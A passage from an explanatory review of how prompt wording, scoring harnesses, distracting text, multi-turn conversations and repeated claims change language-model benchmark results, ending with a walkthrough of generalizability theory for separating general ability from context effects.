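The judge made no difference on MATH because the usual program already checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. On NarrativeQA, the usual method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". Rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, stayed unstable even with the judge. The four small models may have scored so closely that tiny changes reordered them.

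Hua and colleagues also tested whether newer models had become more robust. When the judge marked answers from the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 and its mean rose from 37 to 56 percent, so most of the variation came from the scoring rather than the model's age. Scoring may also explain some of the 45-point gap between prompts for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat.

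The human marking is less reassuring. Three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have little effect. But on the other 27 percent, the template changed whether the model was right. That share was 12 percent on SimpleQA and 48 percent on GPQA Diamond. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next token. On MATH, where the share was 32 percent, the worked examples also changed with the template, so wording alone may not account for the result. Averages can hide such changes, as they do when unrelated text surrounds a question.

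A judge needs checking too. Gemini's marks agreed closely with the students' overall, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but on NarrativeQA kappa was only 0.67. Small judges can be less accurate than the programs they replace. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Qwen-3 0.6B to mark answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only 50 percent of its marks were right, compared with 88 percent for regular expressions and 99 percent for Qwen-3 14B. A small network they then trained specifically for marking reached 98.5 percent.

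Models used as judges can also be sensitive to prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models on ten questions, asking each to pick the better of two answers under two equivalent judging prompts. One judge preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight questions, and the other on seven. The sample is very small, and picking the better answer is harder than comparing an answer with a reference.

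### Twelve models under 26 harnesses

Parupudi varied the harness instead of trying to improve it. He gave 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, none of which was designed to make the models fail. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt formats with six orderings of the answer options and scored the model's written answer. The other two used likelihood scoring.

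The score of gemma4-31b ranged from 31 to 89 percent. Averaged over the 12 models, 85 percent of the answers that earned credit under a reference configuration (letter labels, original order, written answers) became wrong under at least one other. Staying correct under every configuration is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly under each one would have only a 59 percent chance of being right under all 26 (0.98<sup>26</sup>).

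Four different models came first under at least one configuration:

| Configurations | Number | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six |
| Letters in brackets | 6 | gemma4-31b in all six |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all six |
| Instruction to pick the best choice | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two |
| Likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b by one question, mixtral-8x7b by three |

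Parupudi also compared models next to each other in the reference ranking, using only the questions where neither model's result ever changed. The scores differed by at most one question in all 11 pairs. This suggests the ranking depends on sensitive questions, but the filter leaves only 72 to 336 questions per pair, so the models had few questions on which they could differ.

The scoring method affected accuracy most. Average accuracy was 75 percent under the reference configuration. It was 60 percent when counting only questions a model got right under every option order, 40 percent when counting only those it got right in every format, and 31 percent when counting only those it got right under both written and likelihood scoring. Scoring had the largest effect for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest variants and so gave the models the fewest chances to get a question wrong.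 Kamal and colleagues, by contrast, found that reordering the options changed answers more than changing the layout did, but they tested other models and measured whether answers matched rather than whether they were correct.

However, the 44-point drop from 75 to 31 percent reflects a change in the task as well as the scoring. As in the worked example, the likelihood prompts leave out the options, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than making it a probable continuation. A cleaner test would show the same list under both methods.

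### What remains when the scoring stays fixed

Much of the variation remains when the two likelihood configurations are excluded. Under one of the digit-labelled configurations, gemma4-31b scored at most 52 percent, because it was not in the top two and the second-best model scored 52 percent. Its scores for written answers therefore range from at most 52 percent to 89 percent, which preserves at least 36 of the original 58 points. Two of the four winners, llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, drop out because they won only under likelihood scoring. The models still lose about 47 percent of their credited answers when only the format changes, and about 20 percent when only the option order changes.

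These remaining effects may include marking errors. Parupudi's program counts any answer it can't read as wrong, and a model that starts with an explanation may reach the eight-token limit before it gives a letter or digit. Digit labels brought even the best model down to 63 percent. Hua and colleagues numbered the options in a third of their templates and, using a judge to mark the answers, found almost no effect on average accuracy. This makes it more likely that Parupudi's digit effect is an artefact, but doesn't prove it, because they tested other models and allowed fuller replies. Parupudi's analysis doesn't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, but his released records count the unreadable ones, so someone could check.

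Option order gives cleaner evidence of sensitivity in the model itself. With plain letter labels, gemma4-31b scored between 87 and 89 percent in each of the six orders, so there is little sign of a formatting problem. But when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly in all six orders, the score fell to 80 percent. About 9 percent of its credited answers depended on the order of the options. Parupudi doesn't claim that effects of this size carry over to the strongest commercial models, which he did not test.

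### Measuring sensitivity without marking answers

Another approach is to look at the probabilities inside a model when someone makes a trivial change to the prompt. Qin and colleagues did this for 50 open models by measuring interactions, the effects that words have jointly beyond what they have separately. They masked different combinations of words in a question and its options, and recorded v, the log-odds of the correct answer token, ln(p/(1 − p)). For a set S of words, the interaction is

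I<sub>S</sub> = Σ (−1)<sup>|S| − |S′|</sup> v(S′),

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S and v(S′) is the value when only the words in S′ are visible. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner. Suppose v is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, so nearly all the effect comes from the combination.

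In the question about eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half.

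Qin and colleagues combined these changes into a score between 0 and 2, where 0 means no change. The 50 models scored from 1.27 to 1.75. Because the score measures relative change, small shifts can score high. An effect that falls from 0.15 to 0.01 scores 1.75, even though the largest effects have a size of 1. Still, models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers. Scores were lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. They were higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their subnetworks. These factors mainly affected interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words stayed unstable.

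Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function of its hidden state h, the list of activations from which it computes the next token. If two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states that differ by Δh, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in the log-probability of the correct token as slope times distance:

Δ ln p ≈ g · Δh, and so |Δ ln p| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ to the same approximation.

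Here g is the gradient, or how steeply the log-probability changes in each direction, and the double bars denote length. If this upper limit were close to zero, the model would be insensitive to rewording. But in Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the limit rose too. Typing errors pushed hidden states further apart than paraphrases usually did.

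A high limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation is reliable only over short distances. Liu and Chu therefore also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the layers. When they did this three-quarters of the way through Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 0.73, or from about a twelvefold difference in probability to a twofold one. The result shows that the effect of wording passes through these states, though we would expect copying one state over another to bring the outputs closer. Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion weights, several from old families such as GPT-2.

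Neither method parses written answers, so parsing errors don't explain their results. But both rely on the probability of particular next tokens, so they have the first-token problem on multiple-choice questions. Some of Liu and Chu's templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. After the second kind, a model may begin its reply with a full sentence, which makes the letter less probable as the first token even if the model would eventually choose the same option. This may partly explain why, in most of the models Liu and Chu tested, the template affected the raw next-token scores more than the question did. Their results are good evidence that wording changes the computation, but weaker evidence that it changes what the model can do.

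### Which checks to run first

Most of the swing in average accuracy from rewording a question appears to come from marking, at least for the models that Hua and colleagues tested. The changes in individual answers are real, since human markers found them too. The large effects of digit labels and other formats in Parupudi's study remain unresolved. An evaluator who sees a score change with the prompt can narrow down the cause in this order, which starts with the cheapest checks:

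1. Read a sample of the outputs that the program marked wrong, and count unreadable or cut-off answers separately from incorrect ones. A developer whose software needs an exact format should still care about formatting failures, but as a separate score.
2. Mark the same saved outputs again with a better parser or a judge that sees the reference answer. Check some of its marks by hand, and reword the judge's instructions to see whether they change. If the gap between prompts closes, the test caused it.
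3. Run the questions again with enough room for a full answer if the limit cut replies short. Use one scoring method throughout, and show the options in every prompt. If likelihood scores are also of interest, report them separately.
4. Change one feature of the prompt at a time and compare the results question by question, because a stable average can conceal many changed answers.
5. Repeat identical prompts if the model samples its answers at random, to find out how many answers change by chance.

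## How much do answers change when only the surroundings of a question change?

Comparing results question by question matters most when the question stays the same and only the surrounding text changes. Interpreting a changed answer requires repeated runs. If the model still answers correctly in some runs, it has the ability but uses it unreliably. If it does no better than guessing with the new text, it has lost the ability in that context. If the question has no right answer, or the model could easily respond either way, the change shows a shift in propensity.

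### Nonsense in front of a question

Zhang and colleagues placed a message of about 10,000 tokens of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using each of ten nonsense passages twice. A language model graded each reply's final answer, so parsing errors are unlikely to explain the results.

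Let s<sub>i0</sub> be the probability that a model answers question i correctly on its own, and s<sub>ij</sub> the probability when passage j comes first. With M passages, the average change for the question is

Δ<sub>i</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> − s<sub>i0</sub>.

The change in overall accuracy is the mean of Δ<sub>i</sub> over all N questions, so gains and losses cancel. Instability is the mean size of the change, whatever its direction:

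INS = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Δ<sub>i</sub>|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the m questions that suffer most, here the worst tenth:

WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>, summed over the m lowest values of Δ<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the changes on four questions are +0.4, −0.5, 0 and +0.1. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 0.25, and worst-tail degradation for the worst quarter of questions is 0.5.

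Chance alone makes both measures positive. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the nonsense has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both the "before" and the "after" answers at random from the runs without nonsense. They did this 1,000 times, averaged the scores and subtracted the average from the observed score. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, observed instability was 6.7 points and the noise was 2.1, leaving 4.6. As a second check on worst-tail degradation, they used half the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave 29.0 points, close to the 26.2 from subtraction.

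The table gives the corrected results for two models, in percentage points, with reasoning switched off.

| Benchmark | gpt-5.4: overall change | INS | WTD | gpt-5.5: overall change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −1.5 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| SimpleQA | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

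Both models look robust on overall accuracy, but gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions. Some other models changed even in overall accuracy, with gemini-3.1-flash-lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA. Mistral-Large-3 had the largest drop on its worst tenth of questions, 53.2 points on GPQA Diamond. That tenth contains only 19 questions, but on some of them the model may have come close to losing the ability in that context.

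Most of the other losses look like unreliable use. In one example, gpt-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without the nonsense, it began its reply with the wrong option, 19, then worked out the sum and switched to 20. With the nonsense, it began with 19 again but added 11 and 9 to get 19. The model can plainly do this sum, but both times it picked an option before calculating, and it caught the mistake only once.

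Some answers also improved after the nonsense. Another question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 of direct costs and $10 of overheads. When given the question alone, gpt-5.4 answered $23. After the nonsense, it answered $13 and correctly explained that overheads don't count in the short term. The invented words contain no economics, so the rule must have come from the weights. If one reasonable prompt is enough to show knowledge, the model had this knowledge even though it answered the clean prompt wrongly.

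### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model, so benchmark designers can't fix the instability by removing a few badly written questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Questions in both models' worst tenths made up 9 percent of the questions in either, compared with about 5 percent by chance. Noise doesn't explain this low agreement, since changes measured in two halves of the same model's runs correlated at 0.73 on average. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than others. Answers changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse.

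Answers to easy questions can be unstable too. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models whether an item belongs to a set of three or four listed items, using more than 60 million prompts. Average accuracy was 98.6 percent. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that a set listed as hearts, clubs and spades doesn't contain "East", but answered incorrectly when the last two suits were swapped. The wordings that caused errors also differed between models. Because accuracy was so high, the errors show that the models have the ability but use it unreliably.

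The amount of surrounding text affects both how many answers change and which ones. Ten nonsense tokens were enough to cause measurable instability. Worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for gpt-5.5. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short distractions would therefore do little to identify the questions at risk in a long document.

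Models' answers are much more stable when they reason first. Even low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures for gpt-5.4 and nearly closed its gap with gpt-5.5. Asking gpt-4.1 for a chain of thought cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The figures in the table therefore overstate the instability that users see when reasoning is on. However, raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation for either gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

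Zhang and colleagues also replaced the nonsense with either random web pages or 20 earlier questions and answers. On MMLU-Pro, the earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

Laban and Hayashi ran each of their conversations with split instructions ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. They call the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction its aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability:

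A = percentile<sub>90</sub>(S), U = percentile<sub>90</sub>(S) − percentile<sub>10</sub>(S).

Compared with single complete instructions, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average and unreliability rose by 112 percent.

Those two percentages need careful interpretation. In four of the six tasks, each run is either right or wrong. If software calculates percentiles the usual way, by interpolating between neighbouring scores, ten runs give the following values.

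| Correct runs out of 10 | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One more failure can raise unreliability from 10 to 100, while a fall from eight successes to two doesn't change unreliability or aptitude. So the size of the rise in unreliability partly reflects how it is calculated. The conclusion that the models mostly become less reliable, rather than less able, is better supported. Aptitude could fall so little only if the models still succeeded in at least some runs on most problems, and a model rarely writes a correct program or database query by luck. So on most of the problems, at least, the models have the ability but use it unreliably.

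Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so Laban and Hayashi tested whether the rewording caused the drop in performance. When they gave the models the pieces as one bulleted list, performance stayed at 95 percent of its original level. In another version, the conversation ran as before, but the user restated the whole list at the end. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| Model | Original instruction | One list | Spread over turns | Spread over turns, then the list |
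|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Comparing the second and last columns isolates the effect of the surroundings, because the final message contains the same list in both. With the earlier conversation present, GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though neither model has to remember anything from that conversation. Restating the list recovers less than the mediator that Liu and colleagues tested, possibly because restating leaves the model's earlier guesses in the context, while the mediator replaces the whole conversation.

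Neither lowering the temperature (the amount of randomness in picking words) nor using reasoning models helped much in split conversations. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but in split conversations unreliability stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the model later confused with what the user had said. Reasoning helped models ignore nonsense but didn't help them recover from their own guesses, although the reasoning models tested here are older than gpt-5.4.

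Later work finds similar losses in newer models, though not in all of them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split benchmark questions across several turns of conversation with models that look up documents before answering. Some systems did worse as soon as the question became a series of conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

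In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o's fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions are different and may be harder, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop the conversation caused. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) has a clearer baseline, because it checks whether code that worked earlier still works. Over eight turns of changing requirements, six models broke previously correct behaviour in 40 to 73 percent of tasks and rarely repaired it later. The models had already written the working code, so this too is unreliable use of an ability they have. But the task also gets harder, since each new requirement has to fit with the old ones.

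Studies of remedies can overstate how much lost performance the remedies recover. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested ways of editing the conversation history, using the tasks that GPT-5-mini had failed most often. Some of those failures were due to chance, so scores would tend to rise on a second try even without a remedy. The paper acknowledges this and reports a gpt-5.4-mini run on a complete set of 107 database tasks.

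### How long a prompt's influence lasts

Long conversations can also weaken instructions given at the start. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly this happens inside small models. He gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the hidden states at the same point in that text. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

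t<sup>−α</sup>, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7,

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With α = 0.6, each doubling of the distance removes about a third of the difference, and between 16 and 1,024 tokens it falls by about 92 percent. Two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as two sentences that differed in one word, although the unrelated pair started further apart.

The main cause of the decay appears to be dilution. If a model attended equally to every token, a prompt of P tokens would receive a share P/(P + t) of its attention after t more tokens. A 30-token prompt would get 3 percent after 970 more tokens. Later tokens can carry information from the prompt, which slows the decay. When Xiang increased Pythia-160m's attention to the prompt to offset dilution, α in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Increasing attention to an equally long stretch of later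 text instead lowered α only to 0.53.

Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions on the network, the difference is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)<sup>L−1</sup> / t,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the network. For trained models, C is so large that the limit says nothing about texts of the lengths he measured. The theorem therefore describes what eventually happens, and the values of α are measurements. The largest model he tested has about 1.5 billion weights, so the rate in current systems is unknown.

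A prompt can still matter after its direct influence fades, because it has shaped the text that follows. For example, a model that starts writing in French continues to have French text in its context. When models wrote freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier given only the latest words could usually identify the prompt's language, but not which details or phrasing the prompt had used.

This helps explain why some instructions wear off. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, then had a user write to it in English for eight turns. In 78 percent of 32 conversations, the model stayed in French throughout. When Xiang boosted the model's attention to the instruction, the share rose to between 84 and 91 percent, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with so few conversations. The model could write French the whole time, so the change was in its propensity to do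 so. In a separate single-turn test, boosting attention also made the model more likely to write about the instruction itself.

### Repeated claims

Repeating a claim in the prompt can change a model's answer. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied what happens as the number of repetitions grows without limit. Some answers flip almost immediately, some flip only after many repetitions, and others never flip.

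The reason is that attention computes a weighted average. In a simplified version that ignores the positions of words, let the question have total weight a and carry information v<sub>q</sub>, and let each of N copies of the claim have weight b and carry v<sub>r</sub>. The attention head then outputs

(a · v<sub>q</sub> + N · b · v<sub>r</sub>) / (a + N · b).

With a = 10 and b = 1, ten copies receive half the attention, 90 copies receive 90 percent, and 990 receive 99 percent. Each extra copy adds less, and the output approaches v<sub>r</sub>. Hu and colleagues proved that the final hidden state also approaches a limit when the calculation includes positions and all the layers. With enough copies, the model gives the claimed answer if that limit favours it; otherwise, further repetition makes no difference.

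They describe the limit as depending on the question. Xiang's theorem complicates this, because the question is early, fixed text, and its direct influence should vanish as the claim is repeated endlessly. If both sets of assumptions hold, the limit can differ between questions only because of the repeated claim or the text after it. The question can still have a direct influence at realistic lengths.

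Repeating a false claim in a prompt adds no evidence for it. If a model answers correctly without the repeated claim but gives in when the claim is added, it has the relevant knowledge, and its errors are best explained by a propensity to defer to the prompt. These errors still lower its score on a factual test, so a tester who sees only the score could mistake them for missing knowledge.

### Prompts that look like tests

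Wording can also signal what a prompt is for. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied which pronouns six open models associate with physical attributes such as baldness or long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender, some contained an explicit instruction of the kind found in tests, and others did neither. They measured the shift between two prompts as

½ Σ<sub>g</sub> |P<sub>1</sub>(g) − P<sub>2</sub>(g)|,

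where P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the shares of probability given to "he", "she" and "they". If the shares go from 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the shift is 0.4.

For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction. The test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

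This is a change in propensity, since the models can use all three pronouns under any of the prompts. It may not be purely a framing effect, because some of the prompts that mention gender ask for a "gendered pronoun" where the others ask for a "word", which changes the request as well as its apparent purpose. The results also don't show that the models recognised a test. Gao and Kreiss point out that texts about gender bias probably use pronouns differently from other texts, and a model that had learned this pattern would behave the same way.

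The gap that Kamal and colleagues found between factual and opinion questions also depends on how the questions are presented. Overall, models gave their most common answer in 85 percent of the variants of a factual question and 79 percent of the variants of an opinion question. The gap nearly disappeared when only individual words changed (93.8 against 93.3 percent) and was largest when the options changed places (48.5 against 32.8 percent). A model that always chose the first of four options would score 25 percent if each option took a turn in first place. The figure for opinion questions is close to that, which suggests that position often mattered more than content.

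A model that switches from the right answer to a wrong one on a factual question is using its knowledge unreliably. An opinion question has no correct answer, and a reply that depends on the order of the options is weak evidence that the model has a stable opinion.

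## How can repeated testing separate a general ability from a context effect?

When a model scores badly in one context, the context may be hard for every model, this model in particular may handle it badly, or the low score may be due to chance. A tester can tell these explanations apart by giving several models the same questions in the same contexts more than once. The results also show how well a model's score in one context predicts its scores in others.

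### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every item (test question) in every context. With 20 models, 500 items and 10 contexts, that takes 100,000 answers, or 300,000 if each model answers each item three times per context.

A tester can then split the scores into parts. Take two models in two contexts, with invented percentages:

| | Plain question | Long conversation | Mean |
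|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model D | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Mean | 75 | 65 | 70 |

Models C and D both average 70 points overall. The average score across the two models is 75 on plain questions and 65 in the long conversation, so we would predict those scores for each model if context affected both equally. Model C actually scores 80 on plain questions and 60 in the conversation, while model D scores 70 in both. These 5-point differences from the predicted scores are the model-by-context interaction.

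Model D has leftovers even though its score never changes, because the calculation compares each model with the average model. For the same reason, a loss that every model shares does not show up in the interaction. If both models dropped by 20 points in the long conversation, the ability would be equally context-bounded in both, but all the leftovers would be zero. So the tester also needs the average score in each context.

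Repeating each prompt then separates the effect of a context from chance.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, estimates how well scores carry over to new conditions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that mark learners' writing. The first step is to decide what the test should tell apart and which conditions shouldn't matter. Here the test should tell models apart, and the conditions, called facets, are items and contexts. Each score is then a sum of parts, with the crosses marking interactions:

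score = overall mean + model + item + context + (model × item) + (model × context) + (item × context) + residual.

The tester next estimates how much each part varies. For the model-by-context part, the tester calculates the leftovers for all models and contexts, finds their variance (roughly, the average squared leftover), and subtracts the variance due to noise. With a residual variance of 400 and 500 items, noise contributes 400/500 = 0.8. If the leftovers have a variance of 20.8, the estimated component is 20, or a typical model-by-context effect of about 4.5 points (√20). In practice, software usually estimates all the components together.

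Suppose the components that affect comparisons between models are these:

| Component | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Model, σ²<sub>m</sub> | 40 | Some models do better overall |
| Model by item, σ²<sub>mi</sub> | 100 | Models differ in which items they find hard |
| Model by context, σ²<sub>mc</sub> | 20 | Models differ in which contexts they find hard |
| Residual, σ²<sub>r</sub> | 400 | Everything else, including chance |

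The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would carry over to new items and contexts:

G = σ²<sub>m</sub> / (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>mi</sub>/n<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>mc</sub>/n<sub>c</sub> + σ²<sub>r</sub>/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>c</sub>)),

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of items and n<sub>c</sub> the number of contexts. With 500 items and one context,

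G = 40 / (40 + 0.2 + 20 + 0.8) ≈ 0.66.

With ten contexts,

G = 40 / (40 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.08) ≈ 0.95.

Adding items instead of contexts barely helps, since 5,000 items in one context give a coefficient of only 0.67. A tester limited to 500 answers per model would do better to ask 50 items in each of ten contexts, which gives 0.89. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a coefficient of the same form to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models.

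Repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for changing it. In Kishore's simulated example, language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English. Five runs of one model with one prompt agree closely, at about 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). But the reliability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models count as error. Averaging five runs with the same prompt and model raises it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two models raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so these figures illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real models.

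The coefficient depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a company will use a model in only one context, the model-by-context variance counts as part of the ability it wants to measure, and the coefficient becomes (40 + 20) / (40 + 20 + 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.98. The same test can therefore be excellent for measuring ability in that context but mediocre for measuring general ability.

A claim about a model's level, not just its rank, must also account for context effects that raise or lower all models' scores together. Suppose these effects have a variance of 30. With one context, the ranking coefficient stays at 0.66, but the coefficient for levels falls to 40/91 ≈ 0.44. The level calculation ignores differences in item difficulty, which largely average out over 500 items.

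The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If they ranged from very weak to very strong, the model variance might be 400 instead of 40, and testing in one context would give a coefficient of 0.95 with the same context effects. A test can put a wide range of models in roughly the right order without separating the best ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated a general ability behind the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, allowing for who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the published one, but only one model from the published top 1 percent stayed there. About 90 percent stayed within the top tenth.

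### What a large interaction leaves open

A large model-by-context component is a sign of context-bounded ability, because it means that at least some models have strengths that don't carry over to other contexts. With the invented variance of 20, a model that is 6 points better than another on average across contexts would still score lower in about one context in six, if the context effects follow a bell curve.

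Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a model-by-harness interaction of similar size in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Across 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses, the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points (a variance of about 12). The leaderboard's published error margins account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

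None of this shows what causes an interaction. A model may lack a skill that only some contexts require, or it may have the skill but refuse or guess too early in certain contexts. It may also answer correctly in a format that the marking program can't read, as two DeepSeek models did more often than others in *ABCD*. All of these lower one model's score more than another's in some contexts, so they can produce the same variance.

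A small model-by-context component can also mislead. The gains and losses that Zhang and colleagues found after nonsense text would largely cancel in a model's average for each context, so they would end up in the residual. Repeated tests let the tester split the residual into chance variation and a three-way interaction, in which a context changes a particular model's answers to particular items.

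Consistent results also don't show that a test measures the right thing. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and averaging over prompts or models can't remove errors that the models share.

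### The trap of requiring success everywhere

Counting an item only if the model answers it correctly in every context is a strict standard, as Parupudi's 26 configurations showed. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each item correctly in each configuration would get only about 26 percent of items (0.95<sup>26</sup>) right in all of them. That score would suggest severe context-boundedness, even though the model does equally well in every context.

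The table compares three invented models that each average 95 percent.

| Pattern of failures | Score in each context | Right in all 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 95% in all 26 | 26% |
| The same items always wrong | 95% in all 26 | 95% |
| Two difficult contexts | 100% in 24, 35% in two | At most 35% |

Only the third model has a context-bounded ability, but its strict score could easily match the first model's. We can distinguish the two models by scoring each context separately.

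In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, clause order or visual details. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each.

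Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6 percent of single attempts right. If the 16 attempts in a family (four at each of four questions) were independent, it would get them all right in about 49 percent of families (0.956<sup>16</sup>). The actual figure was 80.5 percent, mainly because repeated attempts at the same question tend to have the same result. Its chance of getting all four attempts at a question right averaged 93.8 percent. If the four questions in a family were independent, it would get all 16 attempts right in 77.4 percent of families (0.938<sup>4</sup>), only 3 points below the actual figure.

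A model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence against a missing ability, since a model without the ability should fail several similar questions. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had only one failed question. But many variants change a picture or even the answer, so they are similar problems and not strictly the same problem in different contexts. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which suggests that it was harder than the other three.

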